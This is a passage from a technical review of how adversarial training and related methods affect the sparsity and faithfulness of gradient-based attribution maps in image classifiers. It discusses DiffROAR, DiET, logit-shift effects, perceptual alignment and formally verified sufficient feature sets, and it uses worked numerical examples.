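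The elastic net also removes the ambiguity in how to divide a score between two identical pixels. It favors an even split, which has half the squared length of the same score placed on one pixel. This may be why the elastic net gave the most similar maps of the three attacks when Gong, Dou and Farnia trained pairs of networks from different random seeds on slightly different data.

Their maps show the gradient of the correct class's probability $p$, while the attack penalises the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy the loss is $-\ln p$, so its gradient is $-\nabla p/p$. The two gradients differ only by a factor at each image and have the same Gini index. (The paper gives the factor as $p$ instead of $1/p$, which matters little when $p$ is close to 1.)

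The training procedure is short:

1. Draw a batch of images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Compute the perturbation from the formula for the chosen penalty and add it to the images.
3. Update the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, then return to step 1.
4. After training, use the ordinary input gradient as the attribution.

For the ℓ1 penalty, the one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, which is already used in adversarial training, so only the attacks for the group norm and the elastic net are new. A slower, iterative version starts from the one-step perturbation and improves it with seven steps of gradient ascent.

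### Sparsity, accuracy and predictive pixels on ImageNette

The main experiments use ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with 9,469 training images and 3,925 test images. Gong, Dou and Farnia trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, for 200 passes through the data. They report the Gini index, accuracy and DiffROAR, which ranks pixels by attribution and then trains one network on images without the top-ranked pixels and another on images without the bottom-ranked ones. The DiffROAR score is the second network's accuracy minus the first's, so a higher score means that the attribution better separates predictive pixels from unpredictive ones. Scores are averaged over nine masking levels and three random initialisations.

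| Training | Gini index | Accuracy | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.465 | 89.0% | 1.81 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 0.567 | 90.5% | 2.95 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.05 | 0.620 | 84.1% | 2.12 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 0.655 | 78.9% | 1.97 |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 0.501 | 86.8% | 2.57 |
| Group norm, ε = 0.50 | 0.492 | 87.6% | 1.32 |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 0.527 | 83.8% | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.574 | 87.7% | 3.24 |
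| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.618 | 84.7% | 2.11 |

The weakest ℓ1 attack raised the Gini index by 0.10 with no loss of accuracy. Gong, Dou and Farnia standardised the images, so if the attack acts on the standardised values, its budget is about 0.6 grey levels. The result agrees with Chalasani and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10 that even a very weak attack can make attributions sparser. But the description of the accuracy losses as "zero or only minor" doesn't fit the strongest ℓ1 attack, which lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

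The group norm raised the Gini index by only 0.03 to 0.06, as expected from a penalty that allows scores to spread within a patch. The index doesn't measure whether the maps became more connected, and the evidence that they did comes from example pictures.

DiffROAR fell as the ℓ1 attack grew stronger, even though the maps kept getting sparser. With the two larger group-norm budgets, it was lower than with natural training. The differences are small, and the paper gives no measure of their variability, but they don't support the idea that the sparsest map best identifies predictive pixels.

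The improvement was clearer on an artificial dataset with known distinguishing regions. After ℓ1 training, the share of highlighted pixels that lay in those regions rose from 16% to 31%, and the share of those regions that the maps highlighted rose from 44% to 65%. The maps highlighted less of the area that reveals only where the object is. They therefore match the task better, but the naturally trained network may have used that area.

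Adding random noise to the training images gave cleaner attribution maps than natural training but noisier ones than adversarial training, so the direction of the perturbation matters. A stronger attack with momentum made little difference to sparsity. The iterative attack reduced sparsity for the ℓ1 penalty but increased it for the elastic net.

Adding the gradient penalty directly to the loss, without any attack, failed to produce structured maps. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which the penalty and the attack are nearly equivalent for small budgets. Gong, Dou and Farnia attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimising the penalty. Alternatively, the penalty, unlike the attack, may have left gradients large away from the training images. The comparison uses only example maps, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

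### Editing the map or changing the network

Editing a map after training, for example by setting small scores to zero, takes less computation and also makes it sparse. Gong, Dou and Farnia object that the edited map no longer describes the network's gradient. For example, when every feature equals 1, the model $4a + 3b + 2c + d$ has gradient (4, 3, 2, 1), with a Gini index of 0.25. Setting the two smallest scores to zero raises the index to 0.54, but the map now implies that $c$ and $d$ have no effect, when they contribute 3 of the 10 units of output. The same sparse map would be correct if training had produced the model $4a + 3b$.

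They illustrate this with a single image. Sparsifying the map raised its Gini index from 0.42 to 0.72, and elastic-net training raised it to 0.70. They measured fidelity by the average drop in the output during a deletion test, expressed in their main illustration as a percentage of the drop obtained with the same network's own input gradient. The sparsified map scored 17% and the map from adversarial training scored 100%.

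The second figure is 100% by definition. The adversarially trained network's attribution is its input gradient, so dividing its score by the input gradient's score gives 100%, however badly that gradient ranks the pixels. A naturally trained network also scores 100%. The figure therefore shows that the map is the unedited gradient, but not what drives the prediction.

The damage from editing was also smaller in a wider comparison. Sparsifying the input gradient reduced the deletion score by 2.8% over the first 20 deletion steps, 18.9% over 50 and 36.2% over 100. This would make sense if sparsifying preserved the order of the largest scores and left the others tied at zero. In the example, (4, 3, 0, 0) still ranks $a$ and $b$ correctly but leaves $c$ and $d$ tied. Edited maps can therefore still be reliable for the most important pixels, even when they are wrong about the rest.

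Gong, Dou and Farnia avoid comparing raw deletion scores between networks because the scores depend on each network's confidence. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) similarly finds that text classifiers respond to masking in model-specific ways, which undermines comparisons between them.

Agreement with the input gradient does not guarantee that an attribution identifies the pixels a network uses. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) added a term to the training loss that pushed the input gradient towards an arbitrary patch in the top-left corner of every image. The networks were as accurate as before. On a version of MNIST with digits placed on cluttered, coloured backgrounds, the overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the digit fell from 0.117 to 0.002, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The corner contains no information about the digit, so the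 networks must have classified it from other pixels, yet their input gradients would still score 100% on the relative fidelity measure.

Adversarial training is not designed for such deception. It constrains the output over a small region around each image, and this constraint is harder to satisfy than one on the gradient at a single point. But within that region each pixel changes by only a few grey levels, whereas deleting a pixel can change it from white to black.

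Gong, Dou and Farnia also trained gradients towards a target, but a useful one, the parts of bird photographs where experts were recorded looking. They weighted the penalty to discourage sensitivity elsewhere. The overlap between the top 5% of the map and the experts' gaze rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An unweighted ℓ2 penalty left the overlap between 32% and 34%. The weighted penalty made the maps more plausible, but a removal test would be needed to show whether the network relied more on the parts of the bird that experts look at.

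Their own checks were weaker than that. In the first, replacing the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, changed the maps. In the second, adversarial training on random labels produced a network that gave the same output for every image and had zero gradient everywhere. These results show that the maps depend on the network and its training data, but a network with a manipulated gradient could also pass the first check.

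### Adapting a model so that masking can check its attributions

Bhalla and colleagues' own method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), takes a trained network and makes it tolerate the removal of unimportant pixels. For each image $x$, a mask $m$ has a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to replace with a uniform colour $q$ near the dataset's average. Write $x_m$ for the masked image, $f_b$ for the original network and $f$ for the adapted one. The method combines three terms, averaged over the training images:

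$$\|m\|_1 + \lambda_1\|f(x) - f(x_m)\|_1 + \lambda_2\|f_b(x) - f(x)\|_1 .$$

In DiET's objective, the first term keeps the mask small, the second keeps the output the same after masking, and the third keeps the adapted network close to the original. Training starts with masks that keep every pixel. It shrinks the masks while holding the network fixed, rounds them to zeros and ones, updates the network while holding the masks fixed, and repeats the cycle with sparser masks. Unlike adversarial training, which limits the effect of small changes at every pixel, DiET allows large changes but only outside the mask.

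On three image datasets, the adapted ResNet18 networks agreed with the originals on at least 99.5% of images, and on at least 97.5% when given only the masked versions. The most informative dataset contained chest X-rays, with a faint patch of noise added to every image labelled "normal". When Bhalla and colleagues moved the patches to the pneumonia images, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which confirmed that it relied on the patch. DiET's attributions had an overlap of 0.82 with the patch, compared with 0.53 for the best competing method and 0.02 for the input gradient. Because the original network is known to rely on the patch, this result is evidence that the attributions are faithful to that network and not only to the adapted one.

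A test that classified photographs of faces by three hair colours included the random control missing from the road-sign study. Masking the 80% of pixels ranked least important left accuracy at 96%, compared with 59% for a random 80% and 34% for the most important 80%. The masks also held up fairly well when gradients were manipulated. For the networks trained to highlight the corner, DiET's overlap with the digit was 0.454, compared with 0.461 without manipulation, though on the X-rays the overlap fell from 0.82 to 0.63.

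By DiET's theorem, the smallest mask that preserves the output recovers exactly the pixels that predict the label if three conditions hold. The classifier must be the best possible one for the data, the chosen replacement for masked pixels must give sparser masks than any other, and the predictive pixels must not be redundant. If a bird's beak and feet each suffice to identify it, the smallest mask may include only one of them. DiET's training does not certify that any of these conditions holds for a real network.

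DiET gives users a claim about one image that they can check by covering everything outside the mask and seeing whether the output changes. A gradient map can't be checked as directly. However, the check applies only to the adapted network and to one kind of covering, and the original network may also rely on features that the adapted one has stopped using. DiET also needs the original network and its training data, although it worked nearly as well in a test with a smaller, unlabelled set of digits.

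For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on inputs with masked words, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. The fine-tuning makes removal tests more valid, and users can then search for the attribution that scores best on them, but it does not make attributions sparse.

### Newer ways to train for sparse explanations

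Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied a smoothed ℓ1 penalty to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned only its image encoder, using unlabelled ImageNet images and an attacker that moves the encoder's output as far as possible. In ROAR tests, accuracy fell faster when they masked pixels using the fine-tuned encoder's attribution maps, which suggests that those maps identified predictive pixels better.

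Their theory adds little assurance because its bound on the relative error of the linearised attack is very loose. The bound is $5/(2\mu\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of smoothing noise and $\mu$ measures the curvature of the attacker's cost. With their main settings, $\sigma = 1/255$ and $\mu = 0.25$, it is about 650,000.

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports better results from pruning than the road-sign study. Light pruning raised the Gini index for both the input gradient and IG, but ROAD results for IG barely changed until pruning exceeded 20%. IG's maps therefore became sparser before they became more faithful by that test.

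Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, trained networks to output an explanation along with each prediction. The explanation is a subset of features that should fix the predicted class when the others change. During training, a second pass through the network keeps the chosen features and alters the rest, and the loss penalises both a changed prediction and a large subset. In the version closest to adversarial training, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.12 alters the unchosen pixels:

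| Dataset | Pixels in the subset | Predictions that survived the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

These subsets are very small partly because the attacker leaves most of the image recognisable. When Bassan and colleagues instead set all the unchosen MNIST pixels to zero, the subset grew to 23.7% of the image. This test guarantees nothing about an image it hasn't been run on, and if one attack fails, another change within the budget might still succeed.

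A third version replaced the unchosen pixels with random values, and keeping 0.65% of an MNIST image, about five pixels, was enough to preserve 99.1% of predictions. Five pixels surrounded by noise seem too few to show the shape of a digit. The network may have learned a code, such as keeping one particular corner pixel for every 3 and another for every 7. Training would reward such a code because it requires only that the second prediction match the first. The subset would then pass the masking test without showing which pixels the network had used to recognise the digit in the original image.

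## Why a sparse, recognisable attribution can still misdescribe the prediction

The input gradients of robust image networks often resemble the object in the picture. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju credit the first observation of this to a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues on adversarially trained networks. Later work found that repeatedly changing an image along a robust network's gradient produces crude pictures of a chosen class. A sparse map that traces a dog's outline is plausible and easy to trust, but it may not be faithful to the prediction. Researchers have explained the resemblance by the image's distance from the decision boundary and by the distribution of natural images, but neither explanation guarantees that a recognisable gradient describes the prediction.

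### Gradients that line up with the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the resemblance. For a two-class model that predicts the sign of a score $\Psi(x)$, they define the alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2},$$

which is the length of the image's projection onto the direction of the gradient. If the model is linear with no bias term, so that $\Psi(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$, the alignment is $|\langle w, x\rangle|/\|w\|_2$. This is also the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, because the shortest way to bring the score to zero is to move along $w$. In such a model, an image is hard to attack exactly to the extent that it lines up with the gradient.

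For a linear model and a two-pixel image (3, 4), the alignment and the distance to the decision boundary are both 5 if the weights are (3, 4), 3 if they are (1, 0), and 0 if they are (4, −3). All three gradients describe their models perfectly, even (4, −3), which looks nothing like the image. The sparsest gradient, (1, 0), is less aligned with the image than (3, 4) is.

A bias term breaks the equality because it moves the boundary without changing the gradient. With weights (1, 0) and a bias of −2.9, the image is 0.1 from the boundary, but its alignment is still 3. Alignment also depends on how the pixels are encoded. If we subtract (3, 4) from every image and adjust the bias to compensate, every prediction stays the same, but this image's alignment falls to zero.

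The result extends to deep ReLU networks without biases. In these networks, doubling every pixel value doubles every class score, so each score equals the sum of its gradient-times-input attributions. The alignment for the difference between the top class's score and its nearest rival's equals a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. Biases add a term to the score that these attributions leave out.

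To test the relationship in practice, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. They used double backpropagation, the ℓ2 gradient penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez had studied, so their evidence does not cover adversarial training. They attacked 1,000 images per network to estimate the distance to the boundary. On both datasets, networks with a larger median distance also had a higher median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment eventually levelled off.

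Within a single MNIST network, images farther from the decision boundary had clearly higher alignment. Within a single ImageNet network, there was no visible correlation between distance and alignment, and the projection of the image onto the gradient was negative about as often as positive. The average trend across ImageNet networks is therefore no reason to treat a recognisable map as a sign that a particular prediction is robust.

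They also tested attribution more directly, by summing the gradient-times-input scores for the difference between the top two classes. On ImageNet, the median size of this sum rose from about 40% of the median score difference in the least robust network to almost 100% in the most robust, so gradient-times-input came closer to completeness. On MNIST, the share started near 100% and fell below 50% in the most robust networks. The two datasets therefore disagree, and completeness is only weak evidence of faithfulness because a complete attribution can still divide the total wrongly among the pixels.

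### A change to the logits that no prediction reveals

Classifiers usually compute one raw score, or logit, for each class and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but every logit's gradient changes by $\nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any function, a single logit's gradient can be almost anything.

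Suppose a two-class model has logits $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$. Adding $10x_2$ to both gives the second model below, and adding $-2x_1 + 10x_2$ gives the third:

| Logits | Gradient of first logit | Gradient of the difference | $p_1$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$ | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 98.2% |
| $2x_1 + 10x_2$ and $-2x_1 + 10x_2$ | (2, 10) | (4, 0) | 98.2% |
| $10x_2$ and $-4x_1 + 10x_2$ | (0, 10) | (4, 0) | 98.2% |

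All three models predict from $x_1$ alone. In the third, the gradient of the first logit is (0, 10), which is as sparse as a two-feature attribution can be, but it puts the entire score on $x_2$, which does not affect the prediction. Integrated gradients (IG) from an all-zero baseline gives the same attribution at the input (1, 1).

A deletion test that records the logit has the same flaw. In the third model, setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the first logit from 10 to 0 but leaves the probability at 98.2%. Setting $x_1$ to zero leaves the logit at 10 but lowers the probability to 50%. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy in removal tests.

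Adversarial training doesn't directly discourage such a shift. The cross-entropy loss for class $i$ is $\ln\sum_j e^{f_j - f_i}$, which depends only on differences between logits. Changing $x_2$ doesn't help an attacker in any of the three models, so all three have the same adversarial loss at every budget. A network's prediction can therefore be insensitive to a pixel that dominates the gradient of its logit.

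Standard training still limits the problem. On each example, gradient descent moves the last layer's weight vector for class $j$ in proportion to $y_j - p_j$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. These values sum to zero across classes, so the gradient steps leave the average weight vector unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it. The average logit should then depend only weakly on the image. This argument fails for optimisers such as Adam that rescale each weight's update separately, and for networks that someone has edited after training.

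*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters VGG19, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet, so that heatmaps from its logits highlight the upper left corner regardless of the class, while heatmaps from its probabilities are unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients. Much of the attribution literature treats the choice between logits and probabilities as minor. Nielsen and colleagues allow either in their definitions, although they also require functionally equivalent networks to have the same attributions. If "equivalent" means giving the same probabilities, attributions of single logits fail this requirement.

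The gradient of the probability removes the shared term but becomes very small when the network is confident. In the example, it is about (0.07, 0) at $x_1 = 1$ and less than $10^{-8}$ at $x_1 = 5$, where numerical or training noise could obscure it. The gradient of the difference between two logits also removes the shared term, and it is (4, 0) everywhere. But with a thousand classes, the user has to choose which other class to compare against, and the features that separate a dog from a wolf may differ from those that separate a dog from a teapot.

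Even these gradients can mislead if the function has fine ripples. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a small sine wave added to the loss. If the wave oscillates quickly enough, it can change a gradient entry by 10 while changing the loss by at most 0.001. An adversary could gain at most 0.002 from the wave at any perturbation budget, so adversarial training barely penalises it. The linear approximation behind the gradient-penalty theory fails here unless the budget is tiny compared with the wavelength.

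### Why logit gradients look like objects

Logit gradients usually resemble the image, even if they can be almost arbitrary. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reading each logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant. The logit for "dog" then measures how typical the image is among pictures of dogs, and its gradient points towards a more typical image. If most dogs in the training data stand on grass, the gradient may highlight grass even when grass doesn't help distinguish dogs from the other classes.

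They tested this idea with four versions of ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained naturally. Another had an extra objective, called score matching, that pushed its implied density towards the data, and a third had an objective that pushed the density away. The last had a gradient penalty. To see what the logits had learned, Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs and followed the gradients uphill, and then asked a separate classifier to identify the class of the resulting pictures:

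| Training | Accuracy | Generated pictures identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The network whose density was pushed away from the data classified images better than the score-matched one, but had the noisiest gradients of the four networks. A network's gradients can therefore be more or less recognisable independently of how well it classifies.

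They also tested all four sets of gradients on the natural network, replacing the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks identified unimportant pixels better than the natural network's own gradients did. Every test used the same network, so differences in tolerance to masking cannot explain the result, though they might in the road-sign study. But a gradient from another network contains no information about the natural network's peculiarities. It can do well only by finding pixels that matter to many networks trained on the same task. A removal test therefore gives a high score for finding these shared pixels, even when the aim is to explain one network.

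None of the four networks was adversarially trained. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect to score matching, partly because both limit the size of the gradient, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Robustness to unrealistic changes

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju offer an explanation that does cover adversarial training. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, which the paper treats as a curved surface called the data manifold. A small change along the surface gives another realistic image, and a change at right angles to it gives an unrealistic one. If $P$ projects a vector onto the directions along the surface at $x$, the share of the gradient that points off the surface is

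$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P\,\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}.$$

Their first theorem equates this share with a measure of robustness. For very small Gaussian noise, the share equals the average squared change in output from the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by the average squared change from all of the noise. If a model's output does not respond to unrealistic changes, its gradient therefore looks like a realistic change to the image.

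Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in real images. The models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ then give the same output on every real image. The first has gradient (1, 1), which points along the manifold of real images. The second has gradient (2, 0), and half of its squared length comes from the component perpendicular to the manifold. But (2, 0) correctly shows that the second model depends only on the first pixel, so this sparser attribution is just as faithful as (1, 1), though less realistic.

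Robust training does not explicitly favour realistic directions over unrealistic ones. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the preference comes from combining it with the classification loss. The output has to change along the data manifold to separate the classes, so reducing the gradient there lowers accuracy, while reducing the off-manifold part does not. They acknowledge they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

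Their main experiments used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, including adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As a reference, they took the log-density gradient from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and measured how similar each classifier's gradient looked to it.

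As robust training got stronger, the networks first became less sensitive to off-manifold changes, while their sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Their gradients also became more like the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less like the diffusion model's. Excessive robustness therefore reduces perceptual alignment. The same decline appeared on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

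The sparsest attribution maps may not be the most faithful. In Gong, Dou and Farnia's experiments, the strongest ℓ1 attack gave the sparsest maps, but other maps identified predictive pixels better.

Similarity to a diffusion model is an imperfect measure of plausibility. The diffusion model's gradient shows how to make the whole picture, including the background, more typical of its class. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the label, from the distractor, which is statistically independent of the label. They prove in their second theorem that the best possible classifier has gradients only on the signal. Nobody has access to that classifier, so they used the diffusion model as a stand-in, but its gradient can also highlight distractors.

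The theorem also requires that the distractor not help in interpreting the signal, but the definition of a distractor does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with features $0.5y + n$ and $n$, the second feature is independent of the label and so counts as a distractor. Yet the perfect classifier subtracts it from the first, so the classifier's gradient has to include both.

In a smaller, more direct test of the networks' behaviour, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a known distractor, then put noise on either the letter or the digit. A naturally trained network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this relative difference was larger in an adversarially trained network. This is evidence that robust training can make a network ignore a distractor, in which case low attribution scores on the distractor would be correct.

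### Sets of features that provably fix the prediction

Formal verification offers a stricter standard than resemblance. A set of features $A$ is sufficient at radius $r$ if, with those features held fixed, no change of size at most $r$ to the others can alter the predicted class:

$$x'_A = x_A \ \text{ and } \ \|x' - x\| \le r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the model predicts the same class for } x' \text{ and } x.$$

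This standard avoids the problem of shared logit terms because the predicted class depends only on which logit is largest. It also covers every allowed change, whereas Bassan and colleagues' tests of their self-explaining networks covered only the attacks they tried.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds such sets by freeing pixels one at a time, usually starting with those to which the network is least sensitive. At each step, a verification program checks whether any allowed change to the freed pixels could alter the class. If not, the new pixel stays free. Otherwise it is fixed as part of the explanation. The final set is minimal in the sense that removing any pixel would break the guarantee, though a smaller set may exist.

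For a handwritten 2, the explanation included many of the white pixels in the digit and also black pixels to its left and in its middle. The network relies on some of these black pixels to rule out a 0 or a 3. IG with a black baseline scores every black pixel zero, so its map would be sparser and easier to recognise but would omit pixels on which the prediction depends.

However, the size of a sufficient set depends on the radius as well as on the features a model uses. Suppose the earlier linear model, with weights (2, 0.5, 0.1), has a margin of 0.45 on an input. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, an attacker can lower the margin by at most 0.26, so the empty set is sufficient even though the model uses every feature. At radius 1, the set has to contain the first two features.

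At radius 0.2, changing all three features can lower the margin by 0.52, so at least one must stay fixed to guarantee the prediction. If we free features in order from the smallest weight to the largest, only the first feature stays fixed. In the reverse order, only the second does, though its weight is a quarter of the first's. Both sets of fixed features are minimal and correct, so we can't tell from either one alone which feature matters most.

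Wu, Wu and Barrett note that a larger radius is needed when an explanation contains no pixels. On one MNIST image of a 0, every pixel was irrelevant at a radius of 1% of the pixel range. At 5%, their MNIST explanations averaged 180.6 of the 784 pixels. Freeing pixels in random order raised the average to 294.2. A less exact verifier raised it to 330.8 with the original order and 467.4 with the random one. All four averages used the same network and radius, so the number of pixels in an explanation depends partly on the search method.

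Exact verification is also slow. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. It speeds up the search by merging neurons that behave alike. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once, using bounds on their combined effect. Checking pixels separately would not be safe, because changes that are harmless alone can matter together. In the linear example at radius 0.2, freeing either the first or the second feature is harmless, but freeing both can reverse the prediction. The method works on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but its bounds overestimate what an attacker can do. A network with looser bounds may therefore get a larger explanation even if it relies on the same pixels.

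*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which improves on VeriX, directly compares natural and adversarial training. On correctly classified MNIST images, explanations averaged 177.2 pixels for a naturally trained network and 128.2 for an adversarially trained one. These averages exclude images for which the empty set was sufficient, which made up 4% of images for the naturally trained network and 52.3% for the adversarially trained one. If the same rates apply to the correctly classified images, counting those explanations as zero pixels would give averages of about 170 and 61.

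Robustness directly explains the empty sets and may also explain much of the remaining 28% reduction. In the linear example, raising the margin from 0.45 to 1 shrinks the sufficient set at radius 1 from two features to one without changing any weight. A fairer comparison would set the radius for each image to a fixed multiple of its distance from the decision boundary of the network being tested. Both margins in the linear example would then give the same set. If adversarially trained networks still had smaller sets, that would be better evidence that they rely on fewer pixels.

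## Retraining on masked images and planted signals

Exact verification is too slow for most image networks, which leaves removal and retraining tests. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used retraining to compare naturally trained and robust networks. They then repeated the comparison on images in which they had planted the informative pixels. The input gradients of robust networks did better in both tests. This is good evidence that those gradients highlight the pixels that predict the label, but weaker evidence that they more accurately reflect how their networks work.

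### Top-ranked pixels against bottom-ranked pixels

Shah and colleagues test an assumption behind many attribution methods, that features with larger input gradients matter more to the prediction than features with smaller ones. To test it they devised DiffROAR, the score that Gong, Dou and Farnia later used on ImageNette. They rank each image's features by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit, then retrain one network on the top $k$ per cent alone and another on the bottom $k$ per cent alone, with all other features set to zero:

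$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

If the new networks reach 60% accuracy on the top tenth of the pixels and 45% on the bottom tenth, the score is 15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients predict the label better than those with the largest.

The experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, ResNet50 for CIFAR-10, and ResNet18 for ImageNet-10, which sorts 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. With natural training, the results depended heavily on the dataset:

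| Dataset | DiffROAR after natural training |
|---|---|
| SVHN | Above zero at every level |
| Fashion-MNIST | No better than a random ranking at most levels |
| CIFAR-10 | Below zero when under 40% of pixels remained |
| ImageNet-10 | Below zero when under 40% of pixels remained |

Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and larger attack budgets generally widened the gap. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the natural one. Shah and colleagues also tested three other convolutional architectures, keeping 20% of the pixels. Natural training gave scores of about −5, 2 and 1 points, and adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 6 grey levels gave about 15.

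The pattern was the same for gradients of the loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. This rules out one explanation from the previous section, a term shared by all the logits, because such a term cancels in the loss. Retraining mattered more than the choice of gradient. Without it, the ResNets showed the same contrast, but natural and robust fully connected networks both scored above zero.

Gong, Dou and Farnia's results only partly agree with those of Shah and colleagues. Training with their weakest ℓ1-penalty attack raised DiffROAR, but with stronger attacks the score was almost as low as the natural network's. They averaged over several masking levels, which could hide a change at any one level. Their basic attack took a single step, while Shah and colleagues used eight. Neither group tested whether the number of steps explains the difference in results.

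### Earlier retraining tests and the attack norm

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) had already reported retraining tests on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, using ROAR and its counterpart, Keep and Retrain (KAR). KAR removes the lowest-ranked pixels, so accuracy should barely fall if the attribution is good. DiffROAR in effect combines KAR, which measures accuracy on the top-ranked pixels, with ROAR, which measures it on the bottom-ranked ones.

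They scored the loss gradient and gradient-times-input relative to a random ranking. Scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training, except for the loss gradient of ℓ2-trained networks under KAR.

For a given loss of accuracy, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks did slightly better under ROAR, and those trained against ℓ∞ attacks did much better under KAR. Kim and colleagues conclude that ℓ2 training is better for marking important pixels and ℓ∞ training for marking unimportant ones. In their pictures, the ℓ∞ gradients are very sparse but broken up, while the ℓ2 gradients are smoother and less sparse.

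This fits Lunk and colleagues' later finding that ℓ∞ training made CIFAR-10 gradients sparser but ℓ2 training did not. If ℓ2 training improves the ranking of pixels without making the gradient sparser, the better ranking can't be a result of sparsity.

Scores rose almost steadily as accuracy on unaltered images fell, with the same exception as before. The natural network reached only 73.6% accuracy, far below a modern CIFAR-10 classifier, so the size of this trade-off may be different in more accurate networks. Shah and colleagues report a much larger gap between natural and robust networks than Kim and colleagues did.

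### What a retrained network can learn from a mask

Kim and colleagues interpret their results as showing that adversarial training makes the gradient better reflect the network's internal representation. But their test, like any retraining test, measures which pixels predict the label, and the original network may have used different pixels.

Shah and colleagues call this the major limitation of their method, but defend the method with evidence that networks with the same architecture learn similar features across training runs. That defence is weaker for robust networks, because the retrained networks seem to have had ordinary training, and the comparison depends on ordinary and adversarial training producing different networks. A high score for a robust network may therefore mean that its gradient highlights pixels that a network with ordinary training can use.

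The shape of the mask creates a separate problem because it can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on that side. The retrained network can read the class from the position of the hole, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. This example comes from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROAD.

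They describe the problem with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the masked image $x'$,

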